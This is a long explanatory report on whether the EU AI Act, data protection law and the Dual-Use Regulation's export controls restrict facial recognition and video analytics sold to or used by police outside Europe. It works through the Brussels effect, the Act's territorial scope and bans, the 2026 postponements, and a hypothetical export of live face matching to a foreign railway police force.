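# Does EU regulation constrain surveillance AI exported and used outside Europe?

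## What is the Brussels effect, and how could it reach a camera in another country?

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU without a treaty. It happens when companies change a product to satisfy EU law and sell the changed version elsewhere too, or when governments outside the EU copy its laws. The name comes from *The Brussels Effect* (2012), by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. European politicians have since taken up the idea, presenting new laws on digital technology, most recently the one on artificial intelligence, as future world standards.

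Facial recognition is a hard case for the theory. The software turns a face image into a set of numbers and compares them with stored ones. The EU restricts its use, especially by police, but other governments often do not. If the Brussels effect works for facial recognition, EU law gives some protection to people who walk past police cameras outside Europe.

### Bradford's conditions

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) distinguishes the effect from treaties, which governments negotiate, and from sanctions, which one government imposes on another. In the de facto form of the effect, companies follow an EU rule outside the EU even though no local law requires it. In the de jure form, other governments write EU-style rules into their own law. Bradford argues that the first can lead to the second because a firm that has already paid to meet the EU's rule has a reason to lobby its own government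 for the same rule, so that rivals who sell only at home must pay as well.

The evidence for that connection is thin. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), which examined the likely reach of the EU's AI law while it was still a draft, identifies only one EU scheme, on environmental management, for which anyone had demonstrated the connection. Governments have simpler reasons to copy EU laws. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) notes that these laws are detailed and exist in many languages. This suits a ministry with few legal drafters of its own.

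Cosmetics show the de facto effect at work. In 2006 the EU adopted REACH, a regulation on chemicals that applies to every company selling into its market. Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products to comply, wherever they sold them, and Estée Lauder came to use a single safety standard for 95% of its production. Bradford's theory has five conditions, and lipstick meets them all:

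- Market size. The EU has hundreds of millions of fairly rich consumers, so no large cosmetics firm will abandon it.
- Regulatory capacity. The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the power to keep an offending product off the shelves.
- Strict rules. A company that meets the strictest rule it faces will usually satisfy everybody else's as well, so only the strictest rule spreads.
- Targets that cannot move away. Shoppers in Lyon will go on buying lipstick in Lyon, whereas a trading firm can answer a tax on transactions by trading in another country.
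- Non-divisibility. Separate recipes for separate continents would cost more than one recipe for all.

The effect stops where one of its conditions is missing. An EU directive on scrapping old cars had little effect on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese makers adjusted. The effect also stops when companies can easily vary a product or practice by region. Carmakers fit different emissions technology for different regions, film distributors put region codes on DVDs, and an employer can give its German staff long holidays without giving them to anyone else. A merger can't be divided this way. In 2001 the EU blocked a $42 billion merger between General Electric and Honeywell, two American companies, after the American authorities had cleared it. That ended the deal worldwide, because two firms cannot merge on only one continent.

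Surveillance software meets some of these conditions more clearly than others. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market, which is enough to keep most vendors interested, though most of their customers are elsewhere. On regulatory capacity, *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports €6 billion in fines so far under the EU's data protection law but questions whether Brussels still has much appetite for enforcement. European police forces cannot relocate to escape a rule, so the requirement that buyers cannot move away is met. Non-divisibility is the doubtful condition, and Bradford thinks it matters most to her theory. Whether it holds depends on how the product is built.

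### From the camera to the alert

In a facial recognition system, an ordinary video camera sends frames to a server or does some of the processing on its own chip. A detection program finds the faces in each frame and crops them out. A neural network then converts each cropped face into a template, which is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training on a very large number of photographs has adjusted the network so that templates of the same person are close together and templates of different people are far apart.

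The system searches a watchlist, a database that stores a face template for each listed person. It computes a similarity score between the new template and every stored one. When a score passes a threshold, the system sends an alert, and an officer normally compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

The threshold matters because the system makes so many comparisons. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people a day pass a set of cameras, the watchlist has 10,000 names, and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. The system then makes a billion comparisons a day and produces about 1,000 false alerts. Cutting the watchlist to 1,000 names reduces that to about 100. Raising the threshold also reduces false alerts, but the system then misses more of the people the police are looking for. The length of the watchlist, the threshold and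 the placement of the cameras therefore strongly affect who gets stopped, and all three can be changed without new software.

This process is identification, which compares one face with many to find out who somebody is. Verification compares one face with one stored template to check whether somebody is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks or a passport gate opens. The EU's AI law reserves its strictest rules for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. Police can do this live, while the person is still in front of the camera, or later, on stored recordings. Both use the same matching step, and a single product can offer both.

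Video analytics is a broader category of software that detects objects, behaviour or personal attributes in footage, whether or not it identifies anyone. It can count a crowd, flag an abandoned bag, or search a city's recordings for a man in a red jacket. Because that kind of search can follow a particular person across town without using their face, analytics and identification are harder to separate in practice than in law.

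### Who sells, who installs, who uses

A public camera system usually involves three kinds of organisation. The vendor makes the recognition software. An integrator, often a local contractor, wins the tender from a city or ministry, buys cameras, servers and software licences, and makes them work together. The deployer, here usually a police force, runs the system and chooses the watchlist and the threshold.

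*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which compares organisations in four African countries, distinguishes four ways an organisation can be exposed to EU law: the law may apply to it directly, an EU client may pass duties on to it by contract, compliance may become a practical condition of EU business, or customers and investors may worry about its reputation. All four can apply to a software supplier with European customers, but almost none apply to a police force outside the EU, which has no EU business to lose. Contractual duties are mostly passed from client to supplier, and here the police force is the client. A vendor could write limits on use into its licence, but it would be imposing them on its own customer.

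EU rules are therefore most likely to reach the camera through its vendor, and the theory predicts what a vendor will do with the version it built for Europe.

### One version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung treat this choice as a comparison of profits. A company that has decided to stay in the EU and has already paid to develop a compliant version can sell that version outside the EU too, or keep a second version there without the EU's restrictions.

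If it sells the EU version, its profit abroad is R1 − V1, where R1 is revenue and V1 is the running cost of compliance for those extra customers. If it keeps a second version, its profit abroad is R2 − V2 − F, where F covers everything that the second version costs to maintain: duplicated engineering, working out which customer should get which product, and separate paperwork for other countries' rules. Selling one version everywhere pays when

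R1 − V1 > R2 − V2 − F,

which rearranges to

F > (V1 − V2) + (R2 − R1).

A company sells one version everywhere only if keeping two versions costs more than the added expense and lost sales from applying the EU version abroad. The cost of developing the compliant version does not affect this choice, because the company pays it either way. The European Commission estimated that its draft AI law would add 6–10% to investment in a high-risk system, but only the part of such costs that recurs with each foreign customer affects the choice.

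Suppose a company's website must show European visitors a privacy notice explaining what it does with their data. In this invented example, keeping a second site without the notice costs €300,000 a year. Showing the notice to everyone costs €40,000 in extra administration and €60,000 in lost sales to visitors who read it and leave, or €100,000 in total. The company therefore shows the notice worldwide because that is cheaper.

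Suppose a vendor of live police identification switches off live matching for its European police customers and sells them only retrospective search. Keeping live matching for everyone else costs €200,000 a year, for a licence key that turns the function on and a second set of manuals. Withdrawing it abroad would save that sum but add €50,000 in paperwork and lose €10 million in contracts, because live matching is what those customers want. The vendor therefore keeps two versions, and would do so unless the second cost about fifty times as much.

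The inequality is sensitive to the lost-sales term, which can be negative because some buyers prefer the EU version. In Australia and New Zealand, the CE mark, which a maker puts on a product to declare that it meets EU rules, works as a sign of quality. A website's visitors are also the people whose data it collects, so it can lose money if they dislike the collection. A police force buys cameras on behalf of the public it intends to film, so the people who might value the EU's restrictions are not the customer. They can still apply pressure through elections, courts or the press, but these are not the market mechanism that Bradford describes.

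The cost of a second version depends on how deep in the product the change has to go, which Siegmann and Anderljung describe as early or late forking. Tesla met new European driver-assistance rules with a software update that limited Autopilot only in Europe, a cheap late fork. Training on more representative data changes the neural network itself, so a second version would require an early fork, and few companies would pay to train and maintain a worse network for foreign customers. European accuracy requirements could therefore improve the software sold abroad, even if European limits on its use didn't apply there. Police abroad would then stop fewer people by mistake, but they would also have a better surveillance system.

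The inequality doesn't apply well to an outright ban, because there may be no compliant version to sell. The company can stay out of that part of the European market and keep selling elsewhere, so Siegmann and Anderljung expect bans in general to have little de facto effect.

### The EU's rules, and what would count as constraint

Four EU laws matter for surveillance. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how companies and most public bodies handle personal data, including face templates. The Law Enforcement Directive sets the corresponding rules for police and prosecutors, which member states implement through their own laws. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI, including most live remote biometric identification by police in public places, and puts duties on the makers and users of other high-risk systems. The Dual-Use Regulation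 requires a licence to export certain goods and software with both civil and military uses, including some surveillance tools.

In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a package of amendments to the AI Act called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), describes a retreat under American tariff threats and heavy lobbying by technology companies. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), written by a critic who thinks the Act overregulates, describes the changes as more cosmetic than real and their main effect as a delay. The delay matters most for judging the evidence, because although companies may prepare for a duty before it applies, a company's failure to change a product by then shows little about the Act's effect.

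EU law constrains a camera outside the EU only if it leads a vendor or licensing authority to refuse a sale, a vendor to change a product, or a deployer to stop or narrow its use of a system. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU, with the United States the largest source. These mentions show attention to the law but not constraint, because a company can list a law as a business risk without changing what it sells.

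For a change in a company's products to count as a Brussels effect, EU law must also have caused it. In 2020 Microsoft, Amazon and IBM each announced limits on supplying facial recognition to American police. Siegmann and Anderljung cite these pledges as a reason to expect that an EU ban on live identification might have some influence on multinational companies. But the Commission did not propose the AI Act until April 2021, and the pledges concerned police in the United States, so they are better evidence of the effect of domestic pressure. Someone who looked only at the companies' 2022 product lists could easily have attributed the limits to EU law.

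It is also hard to tell whether the EU is the reason another country passed a similar law. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that regulators facing an uncertain technology watch one another and borrow selectively, with no single rule-setter, and that this describes the AI Act better than Bradford's account does. Two countries can then pass similar laws because they had similar concerns. Some scholars trace even the spread of European data protection law to Convention 108, an older treaty of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU.

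The clearest evidence for separating these causes is a refusal that cites an EU provision. A product change soon after an EU duty takes effect is also good evidence if only vendors with European customers make it. If vendors without European customers make the same change at the same time, it probably has another cause.

### What Siegmann and Anderljung forecast

Siegmann and Anderljung worked from the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act and gave separate forecasts for separate kinds of system. They thought a de facto effect likely for medical devices and for some general-purpose models. For the parts of the draft that concern surveillance they expected much less:

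| Part of the 2021 draft | Will companies follow it abroad? | Siegmann and Anderljung's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on live biometric identification by police | Likely not | It binds mainly governments, though it could make foreign sales more embarrassing |
| High-risk duties for law enforcement and other government uses | Likely not | Governments buy in regional markets |
| High-risk duties for remote biometric identification and categorisation | Perhaps | Vendors in a contentious trade may want to meet a "gold standard" |
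| Duty to tell people that certain AI systems are in use | Likely for some | Customers may take disclosure as a sign of quality |

A police facial recognition system fits more than one row of this table, and the forecasts in those rows differ. Siegmann and Anderljung also waver on biometrics. One passage lists remote biometric identification among the systems most likely to show a de facto effect, but another includes it only "less confidently", so the effect is possible but uncertain. Their case for a stronger effect depends on the vendor's need for trust, so it holds only where the buyer cares about European opinion.

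They allowed one large exception to the pessimistic rows. If governments buy from vendors who operate worldwide, regional differences in policing matter less, and vendors again have to choose between selling one version everywhere and making a separate one for the EU. But they read the draft as not covering exports from the EU, which weakened the case for a Brussels effect through European vendors.

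On the de jure effect, they were unsure about the ban but more hopeful about the duties for high-risk systems. They thought other governments might adopt those duties as a model, and that this could prove to be the Act's most important effect abroad. They made an exception for China, which they thought might plausibly borrow European rules for private companies, as it had with data protection, but was unlikely to accept any that limited the state's own surveillance.

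## Does the EU AI Act apply to surveillance systems sold or used outside the EU?

The AI Act applies to a surveillance system if someone supplies it in the EU, if the organisation using it is based in the EU, or if someone in the EU uses its results. A European company that sells facial recognition only to police forces outside the EU meets none of these conditions. The sale is therefore legal under the Act, even if the buyer plans to use the software in a way that the Act bans in the EU.

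### Who the Act covers

Article 2 sets the scope. In the text that the Council of the EU adopted in 2024, three groups matter most for surveillance:

- Providers that place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service in the EU, wherever they are based. "Provider" is the Act's word for an organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its own name, which is usually the vendor.
- Deployers that are based or located in the EU.
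- Providers and deployers outside the EU, if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

The Act also covers importers, distributors and "affected persons" located in the EU, but does not list affected people located elsewhere. In *Automating Authority*, Statewatch, a civil liberties group, counts this among the Act's gaps because some of the EU's own AI systems target people outside the EU.

The EU AI Act applies to providers based on where they supply a system, regardless of their nationality. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret supply broadly to include paid or free provision through a download, a physical copy or online access. A foreign company that gives customers in one member state a login to its identification system has placed that system on the EU market. By the same rule, the Act does not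 cover a Portuguese vendor's sales in Angola.

The 2026 amendments did not change these rules. *Article 2*, a page on artificialintelligenceact.eu that compares the old and new wording, shows changes only in the paragraphs on product safety law and data protection.

### A vendor in Spain, an operator in France, a match sent to Italy

The EU AI Act does not apply to a Spanish vendor that writes surveillance software in Madrid and supplies it only to a police force outside Europe, as long as nobody in Europe receives the system's matches. The vendor is not a deployer, because it does not use the system itself. Developing the software in Spain does not bring the vendor under the Act either, because the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market. That exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so the Act would apply if the vendor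 tested its cameras on a street in Seville.

If a vendor sells the same product to a Spanish police force and to a buyer outside the EU, the Act covers only the Spanish sale. Any benefit to people outside the EU then depends on whether the vendor finds it cheaper to sell one version everywhere or two different ones.

Hosting the system in Spain probably makes no difference either. Under the Commission's test, the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. If foreign police log in to the vendor's servers, the deployer is the police force, even when a contractor runs the machines. EU data protection law has its own territorial rules and may still apply to the servers.

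It is less clear whether the Act applies when an EU company uses surveillance AI abroad. Suppose a hotel group based in Paris uses facial recognition at its hotels in Morocco. Article 2 covers deployers based in the EU and has no condition about where their cameras must be, so read literally, the Act applies to the Moroccan hotels. The argument against this reading is that Article 1 describes the Act's rules as governing the use of AI "in the Union". The procedure for live police identification also assumes a European location, since permission must come from an authority in the member state where the use takes place.

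The literal reading seems stronger as a matter of general scope, because the drafters limited providers by place of supply and could have limited deployers by place of use in the same sentence. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question. Even the literal reading would be easy to avoid, because a Moroccan subsidiary that decides for itself how to use the cameras would probably be the deployer, and it is not based in the EU. A French contractor that runs cameras for the Moroccan police would usually fall outside the Act too, since the police decide how to use them.

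Suppose that Italian police pay a company outside the EU to search for a face in its system and send back a name. The Act applies to the company because the police use the system's output in the EU, even though nobody has supplied the system there. The drafters added this rule to stop European organisations from escaping the Act by contracting the work out. Its limits are slightly unclear because Article 2 requires only that someone uses the output in the EU, while the preamble refers to output *intended* for use there.

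The Act is more lenient toward foreign police forces than foreign companies. It does not apply to public authorities of non-EU countries that use AI under an agreement on police or judicial cooperation with the EU or a member state, as long as the foreign side provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. European supervisory authorities judge whether the safeguards are adequate. The exclusion can also cover private contractors working for the foreign authority. For example, a foreign force that finds a suspect on its own cameras and gives the name to Italian police under such an agreement does not have to change its system, though the Italian police remain responsible for what they do with the match.

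The Act also excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation is involved. A private firm that runs live identification for an intelligence agency is therefore exempt, but it would be covered if it did the same work for the police. A vendor that markets one system in the EU for both national security and policing has to comply. Governments cannot classify any purpose they like as national security, because the Court of Justice has tied the term to threats that could seriously destabilise a country and has ruled that road safety, for example, does not qualify.

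### Bans on selling and bans on using

Article 5 lists the practices that the Act prohibits. Six of them concern surveillance:

| Practice | Does the Act ban supplying it in the EU? | Does the Act ban using it? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Yes | Yes | Only if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Yes | Yes | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
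| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | Yes | Yes | Targeted collection is outside the ban |
| Inferring emotions | Yes | Yes | Only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, religion, politics or sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data is outside the ban |
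| Live remote biometric identification | No | Yes | Only for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions |

The second column covers only supply within the EU. A vendor in Paris may not sell a school in Lyon software that infers pupils' emotions, but the Act does not stop it from selling the same software to a school in Dakar. A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Sales outside the EU count towards that turnover but can't trigger the fine.

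Live identification is the practice that matters most for police cameras, and the Act doesn't ban its sale even inside Europe. The European Commission says in its guidelines that the ban on these systems "only applies to their use". The distinction goes back to the first draft. A 2021 presentation in the files of the Council of the EU lists manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring as practices that would be illegal both to supply and to use, and puts live police identification in a separate category.

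The distinction between selling and using live matching weakens the case for a Brussels effect. A vendor can legally supply a German police force with software that includes live matching, and the police break the law only if they use it outside the exceptions. If the European version includes live matching, a vendor that sells the same version everywhere will export that function too.

### How strict is the rule inside the EU?

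European police may use live identification in public places for three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify someone suspected of an offence on the Act's list, if that offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

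Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, within limits of time and place. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. No authority may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the system's output.

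These exceptions apply only if a member state passes a national law permitting live identification, which may cover all three purposes or only some of them. Without such a law, the ban is total. A member state can also be stricter than the Act. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs under the EU treaties that let them decline to apply the rule. The Act therefore limits what most member states can permit but does not set a single rule for Europe, so a comparison with a police force in another part of the world has to name the European country.

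The ban also leaves out a good deal of surveillance. It applies only in publicly accessible spaces, which include shops, stadiums and railway stations but not prisons or border control areas. It covers only law enforcement, so a shop that scans its customers for its own purposes falls under data protection law instead. The Act allows searches of recordings after the event, subject to duties that have not yet started.

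In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban Pride marches and to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attending a banned march is a minor offence that carries far less than a four-year sentence, so none of the three exceptions can cover it. The system's legality under Article 5 therefore depends on whether it counts as live. Civil rights groups argued that it was close enough to live to be illegal. The Act treats identification after "limited short delays" as live, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few moments, and identification after a "significant delay" as retrospective. It does not define either delay in minutes or hours.

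In Austria the dispute is over clearly retrospective searches. Police compare images of unknown suspects with photographs in their own files, and have done so after demonstrations. Critics question whether Austrian police law gives officers enough authority. The AI Act's ban doesn't apply to these searches because it covers only live use. The Act will require police to get approval for some retrospective searches within 48 hours, but it exempts the first identification of a suspect from facts linked to the offence. That exemption could cover identifying someone from a photograph of a protest.

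The police helped to shape these rules. Statewatch obtained a document in which an informal group of senior European police officers takes credit for "important changes" in the Council's position, including on remote biometrics and on exceptions for law enforcement. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their influence, but the final exceptions are consistent with the group's account. Vendors can still sell face matching to European police for searching recordings and, in some countries, for live use.

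### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, in its final form the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to start. The position now is:

| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Article 5 bans on surveillance practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is in use on them, with exceptions for police | 2 August 2026 |
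| New bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for remote biometric identification and for listed police uses | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Lawmakers explain the postponement by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had not set up the authorities that would apply them.

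The postponed duties are the most likely to change a product. A provider of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, test it against metrics set in advance, and train it on data of adequate quality. These duties don't apply yet, so no study can have measured their effect abroad.

The transitional rules also give vendors a reason not to redesign old products. A vendor that has supplied at least one unit of a model in the EU before the new date can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, including the police, lose this exemption in August 2030. Until then, a vendor could sell an unchanged pre-2028 design both to a European police force and abroad.

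The data rules may also do less for people abroad than they appear to. Training data must represent the people the system is meant to analyze and take account of where it will be used. For a product sold in the EU, those people are mostly in Europe. A system that meets the European standard could still make more mistakes on faces in Nairobi or Manila, and the Act does not require the vendor to check, because nobody in the EU uses that output.

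### The export ban that Parliament wanted

During the negotiations, the European Parliament tried to extend the Act to exports. Its official position was that "it is appropriate to prohibit the export" of systems whose use the Act classed as unacceptable. *Blocked in Europe, deployed abroad* (Schmidt and Coelho, 2026) reports that the other EU institutions gave the idea little support and that the final law contains no such ban.

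Supporters of the ban mainly argued that the EU was being inconsistent. In Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse*, a statement made during the negotiations, adviser Mher Hakobyan accused lawmakers of a "flagrant double-standard" for presenting the EU as a leader in trustworthy AI while allowing its companies to sell abroad what the lawmakers wanted to ban at home. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament who backed the ban, made much the same argument to Schmidt and Coelho.

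Caitlin Bishop of the campaign group Privacy International, discussing a Slovak company's face matching software in Brazilian schools, said that Brazil's data protection law is not very different from Europe's, but "there is a huge problem with enforcement". If she is right, persuading other countries to copy European law will not be enough. Export controls would put the decision with authorities that have more capacity to enforce it.

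Opponents can answer that a ban would cost European companies sales without protecting anyone, because the buyer would go to a vendor in another country. A foreign police force could replace a European supplier of ordinary face matching fairly easily, since many companies around the world sell it. The argument is weaker for specialised software or installed systems, where changing supplier would take time and money. It also does not answer Amnesty's complaint about European companies taking part in abuse, which holds even if someone else would have made the sale.

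An export ban would also be hard to define, because the Act bans certain uses of live identification, and the same software can legally search recordings or, under one of the exceptions, look for a missing child. Banning export of the software would stop vendors from selling foreign police something that European police may buy. Banning export only for prohibited uses would require the vendor, or some authority, to predict what the buyer will do. This narrower ban would also not have covered the Brazilian schools, since the Act does not prohibit face matching for attendance. The European decisions against similar school projects were based on data protection law.

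Some opponents would also say that another country's parliament is entitled to decide how its police work. This argument carries weight where voters and courts can correct the decision, but much less where the government uses the system against the people who would otherwise challenge it. A general ban would treat both kinds of country alike.

The definition problem and the sovereignty objection both favour having an authority assess the buyer and the likely use before each sale. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation already works this way, so opponents could also argue that the AI Act was the wrong place for export rules. The strength of that argument depends on how well the regulation covers facial recognition.

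## Do EU export controls stop facial recognition and video analytics?

EU export controls can stop a sale of facial recognition software, but no published evidence shows that they have. The EU's list of controlled goods does not name facial recognition. A vendor therefore needs a licence only if its product meets a narrow definition of surveillance equipment and either the authorities have warned the vendor about the buyer or the vendor knows that the buyer plans to use the product for repression. EU governments received 320 applications to export surveillance equipment in 2024, and 312 were for products other than facial recognition, mostly telecommunications interception systems.

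### What needs a licence

Regulation (EU) 2021/821, known as the Dual-Use Regulation, took its present form in September 2021. It applies in every member state, but national authorities issue the licences. Its Annex I lists more than 1,800 goods, programs and technologies with both civil and military uses, from nuclear reactors to lasers. Anyone who sends a listed item out of the EU needs a licence, whoever the buyer is.

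Some export authorisations do not involve a decision about a particular sale. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts about 133,000 authorisations and notifications for dual-use goods in 2024, of which about 89,000 came under EU general authorisations. These are standing permissions for exporters who meet set conditions, and nearly all of their use was for exports to ten countries, including the United States, Japan and Norway. For a more sensitive buyer, an exporter usually applies for an individual licence, and officials then review the exporter, the product and the end user.

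The EU's export control list covers six kinds of surveillance tool, according to the Council of the EU's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5*, which the Commission published in October 2024. The six are systems that intercept phone traffic, systems that index internet traffic on a national scale, tools for controlling spyware, software police use to analyse intercepted communications, code-breaking equipment, and forensic tools that extract data from locked phones.

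All six concern communications or devices, partly because the scandals that led to the controls involved phones and computers, and hardly involved cameras. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), a study of surveillance exports from the EU, recounts this history. In the early 2010s researchers found that governments in Egypt, Bahrain, Ethiopia and elsewhere were using European spyware. Libya's use of interception equipment led to controls on such systems in 2012. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 governments agree on lists of sensitive goods, added intrusion software and network surveillance. The Commission proposed the present regulation in 2016, with these cases in mind.

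Lists also go out of date. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that governments find it hard to keep them complete where technology moves quickly, and that some products fall just short of the technical thresholds. Governments therefore add catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its likely use or user. Article 5 of the regulation is the catch-all for surveillance, and it can take effect in two ways:

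- The national authority tells the exporter that the items are, or may be, meant for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. The exporter then needs a licence.
- The exporter learns from its own checks that the items are meant for such a purpose. It must then notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

In both cases the product must also be a "cyber-surveillance item" as the regulation defines it. If it isn't, Article 5 does not apply, even if the exporter knows the buyer's plans. A separate catch-all covers weapons of mass destruction and some military uses, and EU sanctions have restricted sales of certain surveillance equipment to a few countries, including Belarus, Iran and Myanmar. Whether export controls cover an ordinary sale of face matching to a foreign police force therefore depends mostly on the definition of a cyber-surveillance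 item.

### "Specially designed" for "covert" surveillance

A cyber-surveillance item is a dual-use item "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring or analysing data "from information and telecommunication systems". The Council's guidelines interpret each of these phrases. They do not bind exporters, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard points out, but a company that departs from them risks having its national authority disagree.

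A product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance only if that was the main purpose of its development, although it can have other uses. This excludes software for billing, marketing or network security, even if a government could use it for spying. Face-matching vendors also have an obvious defence, because the same neural network can find a suspect in a crowd or check a traveller's identity at a passport gate.

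Surveillance is covert if the people being watched don't know about it and so can't avoid it or change their behaviour. A camera in plain view can still count as covert in certain cases, if somebody uses its data for a purpose that passers-by don't know about. The definition therefore tests both the maker's intentions and whether the surveillance is covert, which partly depends on the user's conduct. A vendor in Europe controls only the first.

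Human Rights Watch lists video surveillance among the technologies that the catch-all might cover, but the guidelines exclude ordinary video surveillance systems and cameras that film people in public places from the definition of cyber-surveillance items. The exclusion applies even to high-resolution cameras, because they do not collect data from an information or telecommunication system. However, the guidelines accept that a camera network combined with artificial intelligence "could potentially be" a cyber-surveillance item as a whole, even though the cameras alone are not.

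Under the guidelines, facial and emotion recognition do not automatically fall within the definition, since both have other uses, such as checking an identity. Software that can monitor or analyse stored video images could fall within it, but only if a careful check shows that its makers specially designed it for covert surveillance.

This emphasis on stored images reverses the priorities of the AI Act, which is stricter about live identification than about searches of recordings. The export guidelines most clearly cover software that searches recorded footage. A live system can probably qualify too, because its frames pass through a network and a server before the software compares them, and the guidelines define information systems broadly enough to include both. But a vendor would have more room to dispute whether the guidelines cover live matching.

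Similarly, the controls may cover some other video analytics but not all. Software that watches for an abandoned bag or a broken fence is not covered, because the definition does not include the surveillance of objects and sites. Software that searches a city's recordings for a man in a red jacket analyses stored images of a person, so it could be covered if its makers built it mainly for secret tracking.

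When it is unclear whether an unlisted product meets the definition of a cyber-surveillance item, national officials and the European Commission can discuss it in the Surveillance Technology Expert Group, which decides case by case. The Commission describes this procedure in its annual report but does not publish the decisions, so a vendor cannot look up how the group treated a similar product.

### A railway police force orders live face matching

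Suppose a vendor in Spain makes software that compares faces in live video with a watchlist, and the railway police of a country outside Europe want it in forty stations. A local integrator wins the tender, buys the cameras elsewhere and orders the software from Spain. The AI Act does not apply, because nobody supplies the system or uses its results in the EU.

The Dual-Use Regulation can apply because sending software abroad is an export, even by download. Under the regulation's definition, which Respectus' *EU* (2024) reproduces, the exporter is the company that holds the contract with the foreign customer and decides to send the goods. Here that is the Spanish vendor. If an integrator in Portugal had taken the order and delivered the system, the integrator would be the exporter. The vendor's sale from Spain to Portugal would normally need no licence, although the vendor knows far more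 than the integrator about what the software can do.

Face matching is not on the list, so the next question is whether it meets the definition. The vendor's development records matter here. A vendor that developed its matching engine for passport gates and added live video later can argue that covert surveillance was never the main purpose. That argument is harder to make for a product built from the start to pick out people on a watchlist as they walk past, though the vendor can still reply that it designed the product for open use, with signs at the station door.

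The railway police decide what to put on the signs. If they tell passengers that the cameras look for wanted criminals by face, the surveillance is not obviously covert, though the warning may be of little use to a commuter with no other way to work. If they mention only passenger safety while searching for members of an opposition party, there are good grounds under the guidelines for calling the surveillance covert. The vendor may not know in advance which will happen. A function for searching stored recordings would strengthen the case for control, since the guidelines specifically mention the analysis of stored images.

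The authorities must then connect the sale with repression or serious abuse. Finding pickpockets would not qualify, but identifying strike organisers so that the police can detain them without lawful grounds would, because the EU's definition of internal repression includes arbitrary detention. An abuse can be serious because it is widespread or because it gravely harms a few people. Findings by the United Nations, the EU or the Council of Europe carry weight, but the guidelines do not require them.

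The vendor's duty to notify also depends on what it knows. "Aware" means having positive knowledge of the intended misuse, not just knowing that misuse is possible. But the guidelines expect the vendor to have taken steps to find out, and Germany's export authority tells companies that "passivity does not protect". The guidelines suggest that exporters read the buyer's statement of intended use, study the human rights situation in the country and look for red flags. These include advertising that promotes the product for covert surveillance, reports that a similar product has been used for repression elsewhere, and a buyer with close ties to a government that has a record of abuse. Every police force has close ties to its government, so for this buyer the last red flag depends on the government's record.

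If a tender calls for software to identify "participants in unauthorised gatherings", and the vendor has read United Nations reports of arrests after such gatherings, the vendor would struggle to deny knowing how the software would be used. If the tender's only stated aim is safer stations and the country's record is mixed, the vendor knows only of a risk and can ship the software without telling anyone.

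The authority can require a licence if the software merely *may be* meant for repression, but it first has to learn of the sale. An exporter that is unsure how the software will be used has no duty to report it. Article 5 therefore works best when the exporter has evidence that its customer plans to use the software for repression and gives that evidence to the authority. Human Rights Watch makes the same criticism, pointing out that it is not in the exporter's interest to notify the authority.

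If the vendor notifies them, Spanish officials decide whether to require a licence and, if so, whether to grant it. EU rules written for arms exports call for refusal if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer will use the goods for internal repression. The Dual-Use Regulation requires officials to take those rules into account, a requirement Human Rights Watch considers too weak.

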